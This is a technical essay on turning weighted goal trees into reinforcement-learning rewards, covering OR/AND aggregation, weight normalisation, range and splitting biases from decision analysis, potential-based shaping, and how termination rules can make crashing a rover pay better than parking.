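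In one of Ahmad's simulations, a wheeled robot had to visit two regions while avoiding an obstacle. A search guided by minimum and maximum ended with a plan that violated the requirement and scored about −0.35. Two searches guided by the arithmetic-geometric mean reached about 0.93 and 0.95. The better one also used Fulfillment Priority Logic to balance the goals.

The arithmetic-geometric mean suits OR nodes poorly, because meeting one alternative should be enough. Scores run from −1 to 1, and unless all of them are negative, the formula replaces negative scores with 0 and takes the average. Perfectly meeting one of two alternatives and failing the other therefore gives 0.5, while perfectly meeting both gives 1. An agent that had already achieved the goal through one alternative would still have a reason to pursue the other.

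An earlier approach used smoothing only to guide the agent and did not change the reward. Sohn, Oh and Lee, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies* (2018), gave agents a "subtask graph" whose AND and OR nodes determine when each subtask becomes available. In a game based on mining and crafting, for instance, the agent needs firewood or coal before it can light a furnace. Each subtask has its own reward.

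Under strict logic, an AND node with three required ingredients stays at 0 until all three are collected. Sohn and colleagues replaced AND and OR with smooth functions, so that each ingredient raised the value a little. They could then calculate how much each unfinished subtask would contribute to later rewards and favour those that would contribute most. They used this rule to pre-train a neural network, then trained the network further on the game's actual rewards. A goal-tree developer could similarly use a smooth OR early in training and the plain minimum later, though nobody appears to have tested this on a compiled goal tree.

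### Either goal over a whole episode

An OR node can also give different answers depending on when the program applies it. Suppose a rover on a two-lane track must keep to the left lane or keep to the right lane. It swerves between them at every step, so its score for each lane alternates between 1 and 0. There are at least three ways to combine the scores:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the maximum at each step, then average over the episode | 1 |
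| Average each lane's score over the episode, then take the maximum | 0.5 |
| Find each lane's worst step, then take the maximum | 0 |

GO4RES applies the OR at each step, so the swerving rover would get a perfect result. This would be correct if the goal were to stay within range of either of two radio beacons, since it doesn't matter which one is in range. It is wrong for the lanes, because the rover is supposed to stay in the same lane throughout. STL can express this stricter meaning because it also uses minimum and maximum over time. "Always" takes the value at the worst step, and "eventually" takes the value at the best. "Always in the left lane or always in the right lane" gives the 0 in the bottom row.

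Taking the maximum at each step never gives a lower reward than taking the maximum of the averages, because the agent gets credit for whichever alternative is better at that moment. Taking the minimum at each step can only match or lower the reward, which is why the package-carrying agent in the previous section got nothing from it.

A better formula for the step reward can't fully solve this. Skalse and Abate (2024) study rules that rank policies by combining several returns. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, they prove that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce such a ranking of all policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Taking the minimum of the returns doesn't qualify, unless one return is never higher than any of the others. Reversing all the signs shows that the maximum doesn't qualify either, unless one return is never lower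 than any of the others.

This result is about ranking every policy. Skalse and Abate chose this strict test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also needs to rank imperfect ones correctly. Finding just the best policy for an OR goal can be much simpler. The developer can train one agent to keep to the left lane and another to keep to the right, and use the one with the higher return. No such shortcut exists for a minimum of scores, because a single policy has to do well on all of them.

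The shortcut also works for an OR node below weighted sums, as long as each run trains on the whole tree with one alternative selected. But the number of runs doubles with every two-way OR node, so a tree with ten of them would need 1,024. The shortcut also requires the developer to fix the choice in advance, much as a requirements engineer would. If another car might take either bay before the rover arrives, the rover needs a single policy that can switch to the other bay.

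Another option is to give the agent a memory of past events, so that the reward can depend, for example, on whether the rover has already left the left lane. Keeping the full history quickly becomes impractical for long tasks. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead uses an automaton, a small program that moves between a limited set of states and records only what matters for the requirement. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way met the requirements more often, and with higher robustness, than agents trained with earlier robustness-based rewards. To use this with GO4RES, the compiler would have to produce the automaton along with the reward and add the automaton's state to the agent's observations.

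## Setting and changing weights

Chan and colleagues let the developer choose the weights, starting from a default of 1 on every edge. With the defaults, each of the rover's four top-level goals has a quarter of the total weight. Raising the weight of collision avoidance (G3) to 3 and lowering the weight of space for disabled parking (G5) to 0.5 changes their shares to about 55% and 9%.

The developer then recompiles the formula, trains a new agent, watches how it parks and adjusts the weights again. Chan and colleagues call this stage reward shaping, but that term usually means adding extra rewards that guide the agent towards success, so "weight tuning" is clearer.

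### Comparing two sets of weights

Changing a weight changes the cost of the same behaviour, so the compiled cost is a poor measure of whether the change helped. In the earlier example, the rover's cost at one moment was 0.875 / 5.5 ≈ 0.159. If the developer raises G3 to 6, the cost at that moment falls to 1.10 / 8.5 ≈ 0.129. The rover's behaviour is the same, but collision avoidance, which was going well, now counts for more. To compare two agents, the developer needs measures that don't depend on the weights, such as how many attempts end in the bay, how many involve contact and how long they take.

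Designers can change the edge weights and the shape of the tree by editing the diagram instead of the code, but a new leaf needs new measuring code. Somebody also has to decide which goals matter more, and a changed weight has no effect on behaviour until an agent has trained on it.

A real change of requirements usually involves all of these. Chan and colleagues take their second example from Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who evolved an antenna for three small NASA satellites by computer search. While the antenna was going through flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna had to work at angles that the old requirements didn't cover. The team gave each angle its own target and weight. In one frequency band, for example, a shortfall between 40 and 80 degrees counted ten times as much as one below 40 degrees. They also replaced one of the three parts of the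 score with a new measure of smoothness, switched from a four-armed antenna to a single arm, and ran the search again, all in about four weeks. A goal tree would have made the weights easier to edit, but the smoothness measure would still have needed code, and the shape of the antenna isn't part of the reward.

Testing a new set of weights means retraining the agent, which limits how many sets are practical to test. The rover's tree has ten edges. Only the ratios between weights matter at its three AND nodes, so those nodes have five free numbers in total, and the OR node adds two more. Testing every combination of three values for these seven numbers would take 3⁷ = 2,187 training runs.

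### Side effects of normalisation

Because AND nodes normalise their weights, adding a fifth top-level goal with a weight of 1 would cut collision avoidance's share from 0.545 to 0.462.

The shares of all the old goals shrink by the same factor, so collision avoidance still counts three times as much as parking position. If the new goal had the same value whatever the rover did, the best policy would stay the same. The developer could bring collision avoidance back to a share of 0.545 by raising the weight of G3 to 4.2, but it would then count 4.2 times as much as parking position, which the developer may not want. The shrinkage matters for any reward that the developer adds outside the tree. For instance, a fixed penalty for crashing becomes larger relative to the old goals.

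Adding a goal lower down is more dangerous, because it changes the balance between existing goals in different branches. None of the rover's leaves measures speed, so a developer might sensibly add a safety goal, "go slowly near other cars", under G3 with the default weight. G3 then has three children instead of two, and the effective weight of contact with an obstacle drops from 0.273 to 0.182, while the weight of time stays at 0.182. Before the edit, pressing on a car at full force was penalized 1.5 times as much as the worst possible delay. Afterwards, the two penalties are equal.

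To prevent this, the developer can multiply the parent's weight by the new total of its children's weights divided by the old total. In this example, the parent's new weight is 3 × 3/2 = 4.5. The effective weights are then 0.214 for contact and 0.143 for time, which restores the ratio of 1.5.

Moving existing goals under a new parent needs a similar correction. Suppose the developer groups time (weight 1) and space for disabled parking (weight 0.5) under a new goal called "park considerately". If the new goal keeps the default weight of 1, time's effective weight falls from 0.182 to 0.133. Giving the new parent the sum of the weights it replaces, 1.5, keeps every leaf's effective weight unchanged.

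A compiler could apply both rules automatically, or at least list the effective weights before and after each edit. Chan and colleagues don't describe such a feature.

### The antenna formula and its source

By the same rule, the antenna's group of three reflection terms needs a weight of 3 and its group of two gain terms needs a weight of 2 to keep the original balance.

The original antenna paper raises further questions about the example. Chan and colleagues present the five-term sum as the formula behind the antenna for the three small satellites, a mission called Space Technology 5. Linden and colleagues used that sum for a different antenna, intended for a communications satellite called TDRS-C. For Space Technology 5, they multiplied three components together:

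F = reflection × gain error × gain outliers

Tripling one term in a sum makes it count for more, but tripling one factor in a product triples the score of every antenna and leaves their order unchanged. To give a factor more weight, a developer would have to raise it to a power instead of multiplying it by an edge weight. GO4RES has no node that multiplies its children, so its tree could not have represented the Space Technology 5 formula directly.

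Chan and colleagues also seem to have mixed up the labels. "Gain error" and "gain outlier" are components of the product, but their tree uses these names for two terms of the sum, which measure gain straight ahead and 20 degrees off to the side. They name the parent goal "Minimize Gain", although the aim was to increase gain. Someone who wanted a stronger signal and trusted the diagram would probably lower that goal's weight, which would weaken the signal.

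The gain terms look wrong in both papers. The specification required a gain above 15 decibels straight ahead, and the search minimised the total score. The printed term is min(0, 15.25 − gain). An antenna with a gain of 12 gets 0, so it isn't penalised for missing the target, while one with a gain of 18 gets −2.75, and its score keeps improving with every extra decibel. Yet Linden and colleagues write that the formula encourages gain only until it clears the requirement with a safety margin. Replacing the minimum with a maximum would do that, giving 3.25 for the weak antenna and 0 for the strong one. The most likely explanation is a misprint that Chan and colleagues copied.

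The fifth power in the formula also works as a kind of weight, but its effect depends on the scale. It applies to the standing wave ratio, a measure of how much signal the antenna reflects back, where 1 is ideal. One term is the excess over 3 raised to the fifth power, and two others are simply the excess over 1.5 and the excess over 1. At a single frequency, a ratio of 5 gives 32 + 3.5 + 4 = 39.5, and a ratio of 3.5 gives only about 4.5. The fifth power penalizes very bad antennas heavily, and the other two terms keep rewarding improvement below 3.

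On GO4RES's 0 to 1 scale, the exponent shrinks the penalty instead. The term's slope, 5x⁴, is steeper than an ordinary term's only above x ≈ 0.67, so below that point the agent has less reason to improve than it would without the exponent.

Rescaling has less effect on a penalty that gets steeper below a threshold. In the revised score for Space Technology 5, the penalty was one unit for each decibel below the target and three units for each decibel below a lower, minimum acceptable level. Dividing the whole penalty by a constant to fit it between 0 and 1 keeps that three-to-one ratio.

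### A weight means nothing without a range

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several pros and cons, have studied weighted sums like these for decades. Their basic rule is that a weight has meaning only with the range of the measure it multiplies. For example, "safety matters three times as much as time" is incomplete without specifying how much safety and how much time.

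*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives an example of a buyer choosing between three cars. The buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. If the analyst scales every measure so that the worst of the three cars gets 0 and the best gets 10, the $200 difference in price fills the whole scale. The Cavalier then wins easily, although the Accord beats it on everything else.

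The correction is to multiply each weight by the new range divided by the range the person had in mind, and then normalise. Monat lists weights for a full correction and for a partial one, and the totals follow from them:

| Correction for range | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partial | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

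(Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord in the top row, but the scores and weights give 3.0.) The wrong car is still narrowly ahead after the partial correction.

Without help, people generally adjust their weights for an attribute's range only partly at best. Researchers measure this adjustment with an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* describes experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber in which the index averaged 0.34, according to Monat. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) ran two early experiments, described in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, and Monat summarises the result as negligible sensitivity.

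The range sensitivity index varies greatly with how people are asked for weights. Fischer's experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods. The index was only 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they compared the value of going from worst to best on each measure (swing weighting), and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they stated how much of one measure they would give up for another.

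A developer who types a 3 on the edge to "avoid collisions" is rating importance directly, which was the method that did worst. The ranges in a reward tree also tend to come from technical needs, such as covering every distance at which the rover might start, so there is little reason to expect them to match what the developer had in mind.

The developer can avoid the problem by answering a trade-off question in real units, such as how many degrees of misalignment are as bad as being 1 metre off centre. With ranges of 90 degrees and 10 metres, equal weights imply an answer of 9 degrees. If the developer's answer is 18 degrees, the distance leaf needs twice the weight of the angle leaf.

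The same arithmetic applies when a range changes later. If the developer widens the distance scale from 10 to 20 metres, a metre off centre counts the same as only 4.5 degrees. Doubling the weight of the distance leaf (G7) restores this to 9 degrees. Because weights are normalised, the weight of the parent goal (G2) must also rise from 1 to 1.5, or both leaves will count for less relative to safety and time.

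Monat instead prefers to fix each scale by what the person would consider truly terrible and truly excellent, regardless of the available options, and then use plain importance ratings. This may suit some leaves, such as parking time, where people have a feel for good and bad. It is harder for bumper pressure, because few people have any sense of the scale.

Trade-off questions can also bias the weights. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people for trade-offs between three features of an apartment. The weights depended significantly on which feature the questions used as the reference point. Using both the most and the least important feature as reference points reduced the bias. They also describe earlier work in which people using two simpler methods, including swing weighting, gave too little weight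 to important features and too much to unimportant ones. If developers do the same, a weight of 3 for safety may well be too low.

### Splitting a goal changes its weight

The tree's structure also influences the weights people choose. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how weights change when an objective is presented in more detail. Later researchers call the resulting distortion splitting bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models it as anchoring, in which people start by dividing the weight equally within each branch, then adjust towards what they really think, but usually stop too early.

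An objective that appears as two items starts with two shares of the weight in a flat list, but in a tree the two items start by dividing a single share. An experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight and could change which attribute ranked highest. The paper suggests that people's answers mostly reflect the order of their priorities and only partly the strength of those priorities, and it names normalisation as another source of bias.

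GO4RES builds in this equal starting point by giving every edge a default weight of 1. In the flat antenna tree, signal reflection gets three-fifths of the weight because it has three terms, all based on the same measurement. In the grouped tree, it gets half under the normalisation rule, and nobody chose either figure. A developer can guard against unintended weights by setting the weights of the top-level goals before splitting them and checking the effective weights of the leaves afterwards.

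The people in these experiments were choosing between things like jobs and apartments, not writing rewards. A developer can also correct a bad weight after seeing how the agent behaves, which someone buying a car can't do, though such corrections may not always work well.

### How well trial and error works

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested trial-and-error reward design on a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

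Thirty participants had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and more than half were PhD students. They tried about four reward functions each. Of the functions they submitted, 53% failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least some positions of the food and water, the best policy under the reward was not the best for the task.

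Of the 30 participants, 83% set rewards by ranking the four situations from best to worst, while only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and thirst was worse than hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. An agent trained on these rewards does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, because it collects 0.3 on almost every step without ever looking for food.

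It is easy to make the same mistake when setting weights on a goal tree, because the weights compare goals at a single moment. Suppose the rover can squeeze past a parked car in 10 steps or take a detour of 20. The penalty from everything except closeness is 0.1 per step, and closeness adds 0.08 per step while squeezing past. Each step of squeezing past is worse than any step of the detour, but the total penalty is 1.8 for squeezing past and 2.0 for the detour. The detour would be the better choice only if closeness added more than 0.1 per step, and with the current weights the closeness branch can't add more than 0.082. The trade-off question should therefore be about whole attempts, such as how many extra seconds a wider berth is worth.

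Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works well with one learning set-up may work badly with another. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. Then they changed one setting, ranked the functions again, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that participants had written, and the highest tau for any pair of algorithms was 0.25.

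In the human study, 15 of the 22 participants whose results Booth and colleagues could assess had "overfit" their reward, meaning they had tried and discarded a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure deserves some caution because "clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, or four steps out of 200 in an average episode, and a difference that large with just one algorithm was enough to count. The rankings from the larger experiment are stronger evidence, although they come from a single toy task and from rewards for four situations rather than weights on a tree.

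Good weights for a goal tree depend on the algorithm and discount factor, so a team that switches algorithms should expect to tune them again. Schwan and Glesner's hand-tuned weights for the pendulum and the lunar lander may not work with a different algorithm or discount factor. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a setting to adjust for faster learning. With GO4RES, this could mean judging every version of the tree against one unchanged copy or a short list of success measures.

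### Letting a program search for the weights

*Providentia* (Bowers, Fredericks and colleagues, 2020) is a precedent for automating the search on goal models. It deals with self-adaptive systems, software that reconfigures itself while it runs. Cheng, one of the three people behind GO4RES, co-wrote it. Its models express a vague goal as a weighted sum of measurable ones. For a robot vacuum, "maximise performance" combines cleaning half the room, cleaning efficiently, cleaning effectively and staying safe.

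Providentia finds the weights with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones. It scores each set of weights by simulating the system with random problems, such as sensor noise or failed network links. On a network that keeps backup copies of data, the optimised weights scored significantly higher than weights chosen by hand or at random, and the system violated fewer requirements. Bowers and colleagues report that optimised weights also did better than manual and random ones for the vacuum.

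Any such search needs to score the weights by something more than the weighted sum of the subgoal scores. If two subgoals score 0.9 and 0.2, the easiest way to raise that sum is to put all the weight on the first. Providentia's score also includes how well the system meets its functional requirements and how often it has to reconfigure itself. These parts need their own weights, so Bowers and colleagues added a second procedure to adjust them, but a person still has to define a good result at some point.

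Searching for weights takes much more computation in reinforcement learning, because scoring each set means training an agent. One alternative is to adjust the weights during training. Chan and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Hu, Wang and others that strengthens the parts of a reward that help with the main objective and weakens those that hurt. This method also needs a main objective that a program can measure.

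Newer systems have language models revise the whole reward, including the weights. In Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent, a model that can interpret video splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum with one component per subtask. The system trains an agent on each candidate, and the model uses recordings of the agents to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong. It then rewrites the best candidate, and the cycle runs for five rounds. With eight candidates per round, as in the humanoid robot tasks, one task takes 40 training runs.

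On two test tasks, plugging in a charger and pushing a package, increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised the success rate from 0.20 to 1.0. Across four humanoid tasks, the resulting agents followed their instructions better than agents from Eureka (0.70 against 0.47, as rated by a language model from videos), but completed the tasks somewhat less often (0.42 against 0.52). The system chooses the best candidate in each round by a plain average of the subtask scores, so the selection rule still weights subtasks equally.

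On the package task, better weights alone might not have been enough. The robot was supposed to push the package with both hands, but it leaned on the package with its torso and still earned the reward for moving it forward. The model multiplied that reward by a measure of two-handed contact, so that pushing without the hands earned nothing. A weighted sum can't express this condition, because it rewards forward motion whatever the hands are doing. In GO4RES, the developer would have to write the multiplication into the code of a leaf.

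## What agents learn from the compiled reward

Schwan and Glesner's experiments show that agents can learn from a compiled goal tree, but that adding detail to the tree can lead an agent to achieve only part of the goal.

### Four tasks and up to three trees for each

Schwan and Glesner's four tasks were Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), Pendulum (getting a rod upright and turning slowly), MountainCar (climbing out of a valley) and LunarLander (landing on a pad slowly, upright and on both legs).

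Each task has up to three trees with the same overall goal. The simplest has a single leaf, which gives a reward only when every condition holds at once. The next splits the goal into an AND node with a leaf for each subgoal, and the most detailed adds distance measures to guide the agent. Acrobot has only one condition, so it has no AND node.

They trained agents with PPO, ten times for each tree, and compared them with agents trained on the task's original, hand-written reward. An episode counts as a success for a subgoal if its last state is inside that subgoal's region. With equal weights, the results were:

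| Task | Original reward | Single leaf | AND node | Distance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Consistent success | 6 of 10 runs succeed | – | Similar to the original |
| Pendulum | Consistent success | 8 of 10 runs succeed | 5 of 10 runs slow the rod but don't get it upright | Better, but the two subgoals still conflict |
| MountainCar | 4 of 10 runs succeed | Similar difficulty | Similar difficulty | 6 of 10 runs succeed |
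| LunarLander | About 80% success | Reward too sparse | Trouble meeting all four subgoals at once | Most runs stabilise away from the pad |

Acrobot gives the clearest evidence for distance measures. In the four failed runs, the arm never reached the required height, so the agent never received a reward to learn from. Adding the distance to the target height solved this. The MountainCar result is much weaker evidence, because the difference between four and six successes in ten runs could easily be due to chance.

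Schwan and Glesner then tuned the weights by hand for the two tasks in which agents were achieving only part of the goal. For Pendulum, they set the weights to 0.8 for position and 0.2 for stabilisation. For LunarLander, they used 50 for stabilisation, 20 for grounded legs, 100 for low velocity and 200 for position. With these weights, the agents learned all the subgoals and met them more precisely than agents trained on the original rewards.

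The comparison isn't entirely even. Schwan and Glesner gave the original rewards an advantage by tuning PPO's settings on them and keeping those settings for the trees. But they also adjusted the trees' weights after seeing what went wrong, which favours the trees. A compiled environment also ends the episode as soon as the agent meets the whole goal, so the pendulum has to be upright and slow for only one step. That may be easier than still being upright when time runs out.

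### Half the goal for half the reward

In Pendulum, failures rose from two runs in ten to five with the AND node. This is surprising, because the node should have helped by giving the agent more opportunities for reward. The reward formula may explain the increase.

Because each exit from a leaf's region cancels the entry before it, a pendulum that starts outside both regions has this return without discounting:

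return = w₁ × (upright at the end) + w₂ × (slow at the end)

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With equal weights of 0.5, a pendulum that ends up hanging motionless earns 0.5, half the maximum, but it would earn nothing with a single leaf.

The agent easily learns to let the rod hang still, but improving on that is hard. To get the rod upright, the agent first has to swing it, which takes the rod out of the "slow" region and loses 0.5 of the reward. If the rod is still swinging below the upright position when time runs out, the agent finishes with 0. Trying therefore increases the expected reward only if it succeeds more than half the time. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, hanging still earns only 0.2, so trying is better if it succeeds more than a fifth of the time.

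Discounting makes equal weights look even worse. Suppose the pendulum first slows down at step 5. One agent leaves it hanging. Another starts swinging at step 20, gets the rod upright at step 60 and slows it at step 100. With γ = 0.99, their returns are:

| Weights for position and stabilisation | Hangs still | Swings up | Gain from swinging up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.523 | 0.05 |
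| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.538 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, completing the whole task is worth barely more than completing half of it, even if the agent succeeds every time. The step numbers are made up, but the gain from finishing shrinks whenever the second half of a task takes much longer than the first.

The problem gets worse with more subgoals. An agent that misses one of n equally weighted subgoals under an AND node still earns (n − 1)/n of the reward. With equal weights, a lander that does everything except reach the pad earns 75%. The hand-set weights reduce this to 170/370, or about 46%.

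Another way to discourage partial solutions would be to add a reward for meeting all of an AND node's subgoals at once, since the node gives no extra reward for this. If half of the total reward depended on meeting both Pendulum subgoals at once, hanging still would earn 0.25 instead of 0.5. Schwan and Glesner didn't test this.

The lander's weights add up to 370 and are not normalised, which may also have weakened the crash penalty. If the penalty stayed at −1, it was tiny compared with the 200 for reaching the pad, although a crash still ends the episode and with it the chance of earning more. The crash condition is also worth checking before reproducing the experiment, because as printed it covers every low position with a horizontal coordinate of at most 0.2, including the pad itself. It was presumably meant to cover low positions on either side of the pad.

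### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Changing the weights can change which policy is best, because it changes how much one subgoal is worth compared with another. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, guides the agent with added rewards whose form provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Chan and colleagues also call weight tuning reward shaping, but the proof doesn't cover it.

The proof comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The developer first chooses a potential, Φ, which gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this extra reward:

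F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, write out why this works. If the extra rewards over an episode of T steps are discounted and added up, every potential in between cancels:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁ = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the shaping terms in the return add up to −Φ(first state). The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

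The theorem also has a converse, which Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other added reward based on the agent's transitions can give the same guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that training usually breaks experience into short episodes, and that shaping can change the best policy when an episode ends in a state with nonzero potential. Its method keeps these final potentials anyway to try to speed up learning, so it loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

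Schwan and Glesner describe their distance measure as potential-based, but their formula leaves out the discount factor. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the two versions are:

- Exact: dist(s) − γ × dist(s′)
- Schwan and Glesner: dist(s) − dist(s′)

Their version is lower by (1 − γ) × dist(s′), a small penalty for being far from the goal. At a scaled distance of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.005 per step. If the agent stayed there forever, the discounted penalties would add up to 0.5. The penalty pushes the agent towards the goal, so it is probably harmless in most tasks, but it means the proof doesn't strictly apply.

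The formula doesn't set the potential to 0 at the end of an episode, so without discounting, the shaping rewards add up to the starting distance from the region minus the final distance. An agent that finishes closer to the region therefore earns more, even if it never gets inside.

The entry and exit rewards at a leaf are also differences in potential, with a potential of 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Setting this potential to 0 at the end of the episode would cancel everything the agent had earned from the leaf, leaving no task to learn. The leaves define the task, so the theorem is useful only for the guidance added on top of them. With the exact formula, a developer could change the weight of a distance measure without changing the best policy, but changing the weight of a leaf might change it.

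The exact formula probably wouldn't have helped the MountainCar agents that stood still when guided by their horizontal distance to the goal. Backing up the opposite slope would still earn less at first than standing still, which would earn a small reward at every step because dist(s) − γ × dist(s) is positive. The theorem shows that climbing out remains the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will discover it.

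### Two good potentials can train very differently

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential affects learning. In one of their tasks, an agent on a small grid has to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and touching the lava ends the episode. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid. They trained PPO agents ten times with each kind of guidance:

| Guidance | Final success rate | Early training episodes ending in lava |
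|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential based on shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Bonus for getting closer, with no penalty for moving away | 0% | 7.7% |

Agents learned significantly faster with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line potential or no guidance. The difference between straight-line guidance and no guidance was small enough to be due to chance.

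The simple bonus failed in all 20 runs across two tasks. Agents could collect it repeatedly by moving away from the goal and back, and they ended up going in loops. Schwan and Glesner's distance measure avoids this because moving away subtracts as much reward as coming back adds.

The deaths in lava are a side effect of setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode, which the proof requires. The potential is negative everywhere else, and stepping into lava ends the episode, so it immediately raises the potential to 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns about 0.5 from the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards have the same discounted total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so avoiding lava is still the best policy. But an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet, so it dies more often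 at first.

For the rover, a straight line to the bay might pass through a parked car, so the length of a clear route around the cars would probably be a better guide. With the exact formula, the rover will probably also collide more often early in training, which matters if it is a physical robot.

Even a shortest-path potential doesn't always help. On an easier task with a wall instead of lava and a 5 × 5 view, three of ten agents with this guidance never learned the task, while all ten without it learned it. The failed agents went in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing still caused this, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out more generally that shaping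 theory covers how to add guidance safely but not how to find a good potential.

### When crashing costs less than parking

An earlier example showed that if a collision ends the episode, a GO4RES rover with only six steps of parking left can earn more reward by crashing. The incentive to crash is even larger over a whole attempt. Chan and colleagues don't report training a rover or say what ends an episode.

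Suppose a rover takes 20 steps to park, with an average penalty of 0.16 per step, for a total of 3.2. Another rover receives the same penalty for two steps, then hits a car at full force on the third. The collision adds 0.27 to the usual 0.16, so the penalty for that step is 0.43 and the total for the episode is about 0.75. The third row of the table shows the idling rover from the first section, which receives a penalty of 0.3 per step for 100 steps.

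| Behaviour | Total cost | Return with reward = −cost | Return with reward = 1 − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks in 20 steps | 3.2 | −3.2 | 16.8 |
| Crashes on step 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Waits for 100 steps | 30 | −30 | 70 |

Crashing gives the best return when the reward is the negated cost, and waiting does when it is 1 − cost, so parking is not the best choice in either case. Discounting barely helps. With γ = 0.99 and the negated cost, parking still returns about −2.9, compared with about −0.74 for crashing.

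Raising the weight of collision avoidance doesn't solve the problem. Even if the weight rose from 3 to 100, the total penalty would be about 1.6 for parking and about 0.73 for crashing. GO4RES normalises the weights, so the penalty for a single step can't exceed 1, while the penalty for parking adds up with every step. Raising the weight also makes the closeness penalty count for more, so careful parking still incurs a large penalty.

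These are the termination and survival biases described earlier. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for reward-learning algorithms, checks for both in an environment with three states, one of which ends the episode. Jena and colleagues found both biases in how long their agents' episodes lasted. Episodes always ran to the time limit when the agents received only positive rewards. With only negative rewards, episodes in the GoToDoor task were shorter, but the agents succeeded less often.

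Rewards written by language models can have the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay the ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't build up in this way, although it can still change which behaviour the agent prefers.

### Making the ending count

Choosing the sign of the reward can solve the problem when episodes end in only one way. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), a paper on learning rewards as decision trees, uses negative rewards for a landing task because ending the episode there generally means success. But a rover's episode can end with the rover parking in a bay or hitting a car, so the developer also has to distinguish between these endings.

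One option is to add a bonus for parking, which has to exceed 2.45 to make parking better than crashing in the example above. However, the bonus has little effect on an untrained rover that hardly ever parks. Its realistic outcomes are crashing, with a penalty of 0.75, and running out of time, with a penalty of 30, so it may learn to crash long before it finds the bonus.

A one-off crash penalty deals with this more directly. The penalty has to exceed 29.25 to make crashing worse than waiting. To make any crash worse than any 100-step attempt without contact, it has to be about 54, because each step without contact can reduce the total reward by up to 0.536. With a penalty this large, however, a rover that crashes often early in training may learn to stay away from parked cars, and therefore from the bay.

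The developer could also penalize a crashed rover for the steps it skipped. If it crashes on step 3 of 100 and receives a penalty of 0.43 for each of the remaining 97 steps, its total penalty is about 43. The totals are then 3.2 for parking, 30 for waiting and 43 for crashing, which is presumably the order the developer wants. This has the same effect as leaving the rover pressed against the car until time runs out, and the developer doesn't have to choose a separate penalty for crashing. However, the total depends on the time limit.

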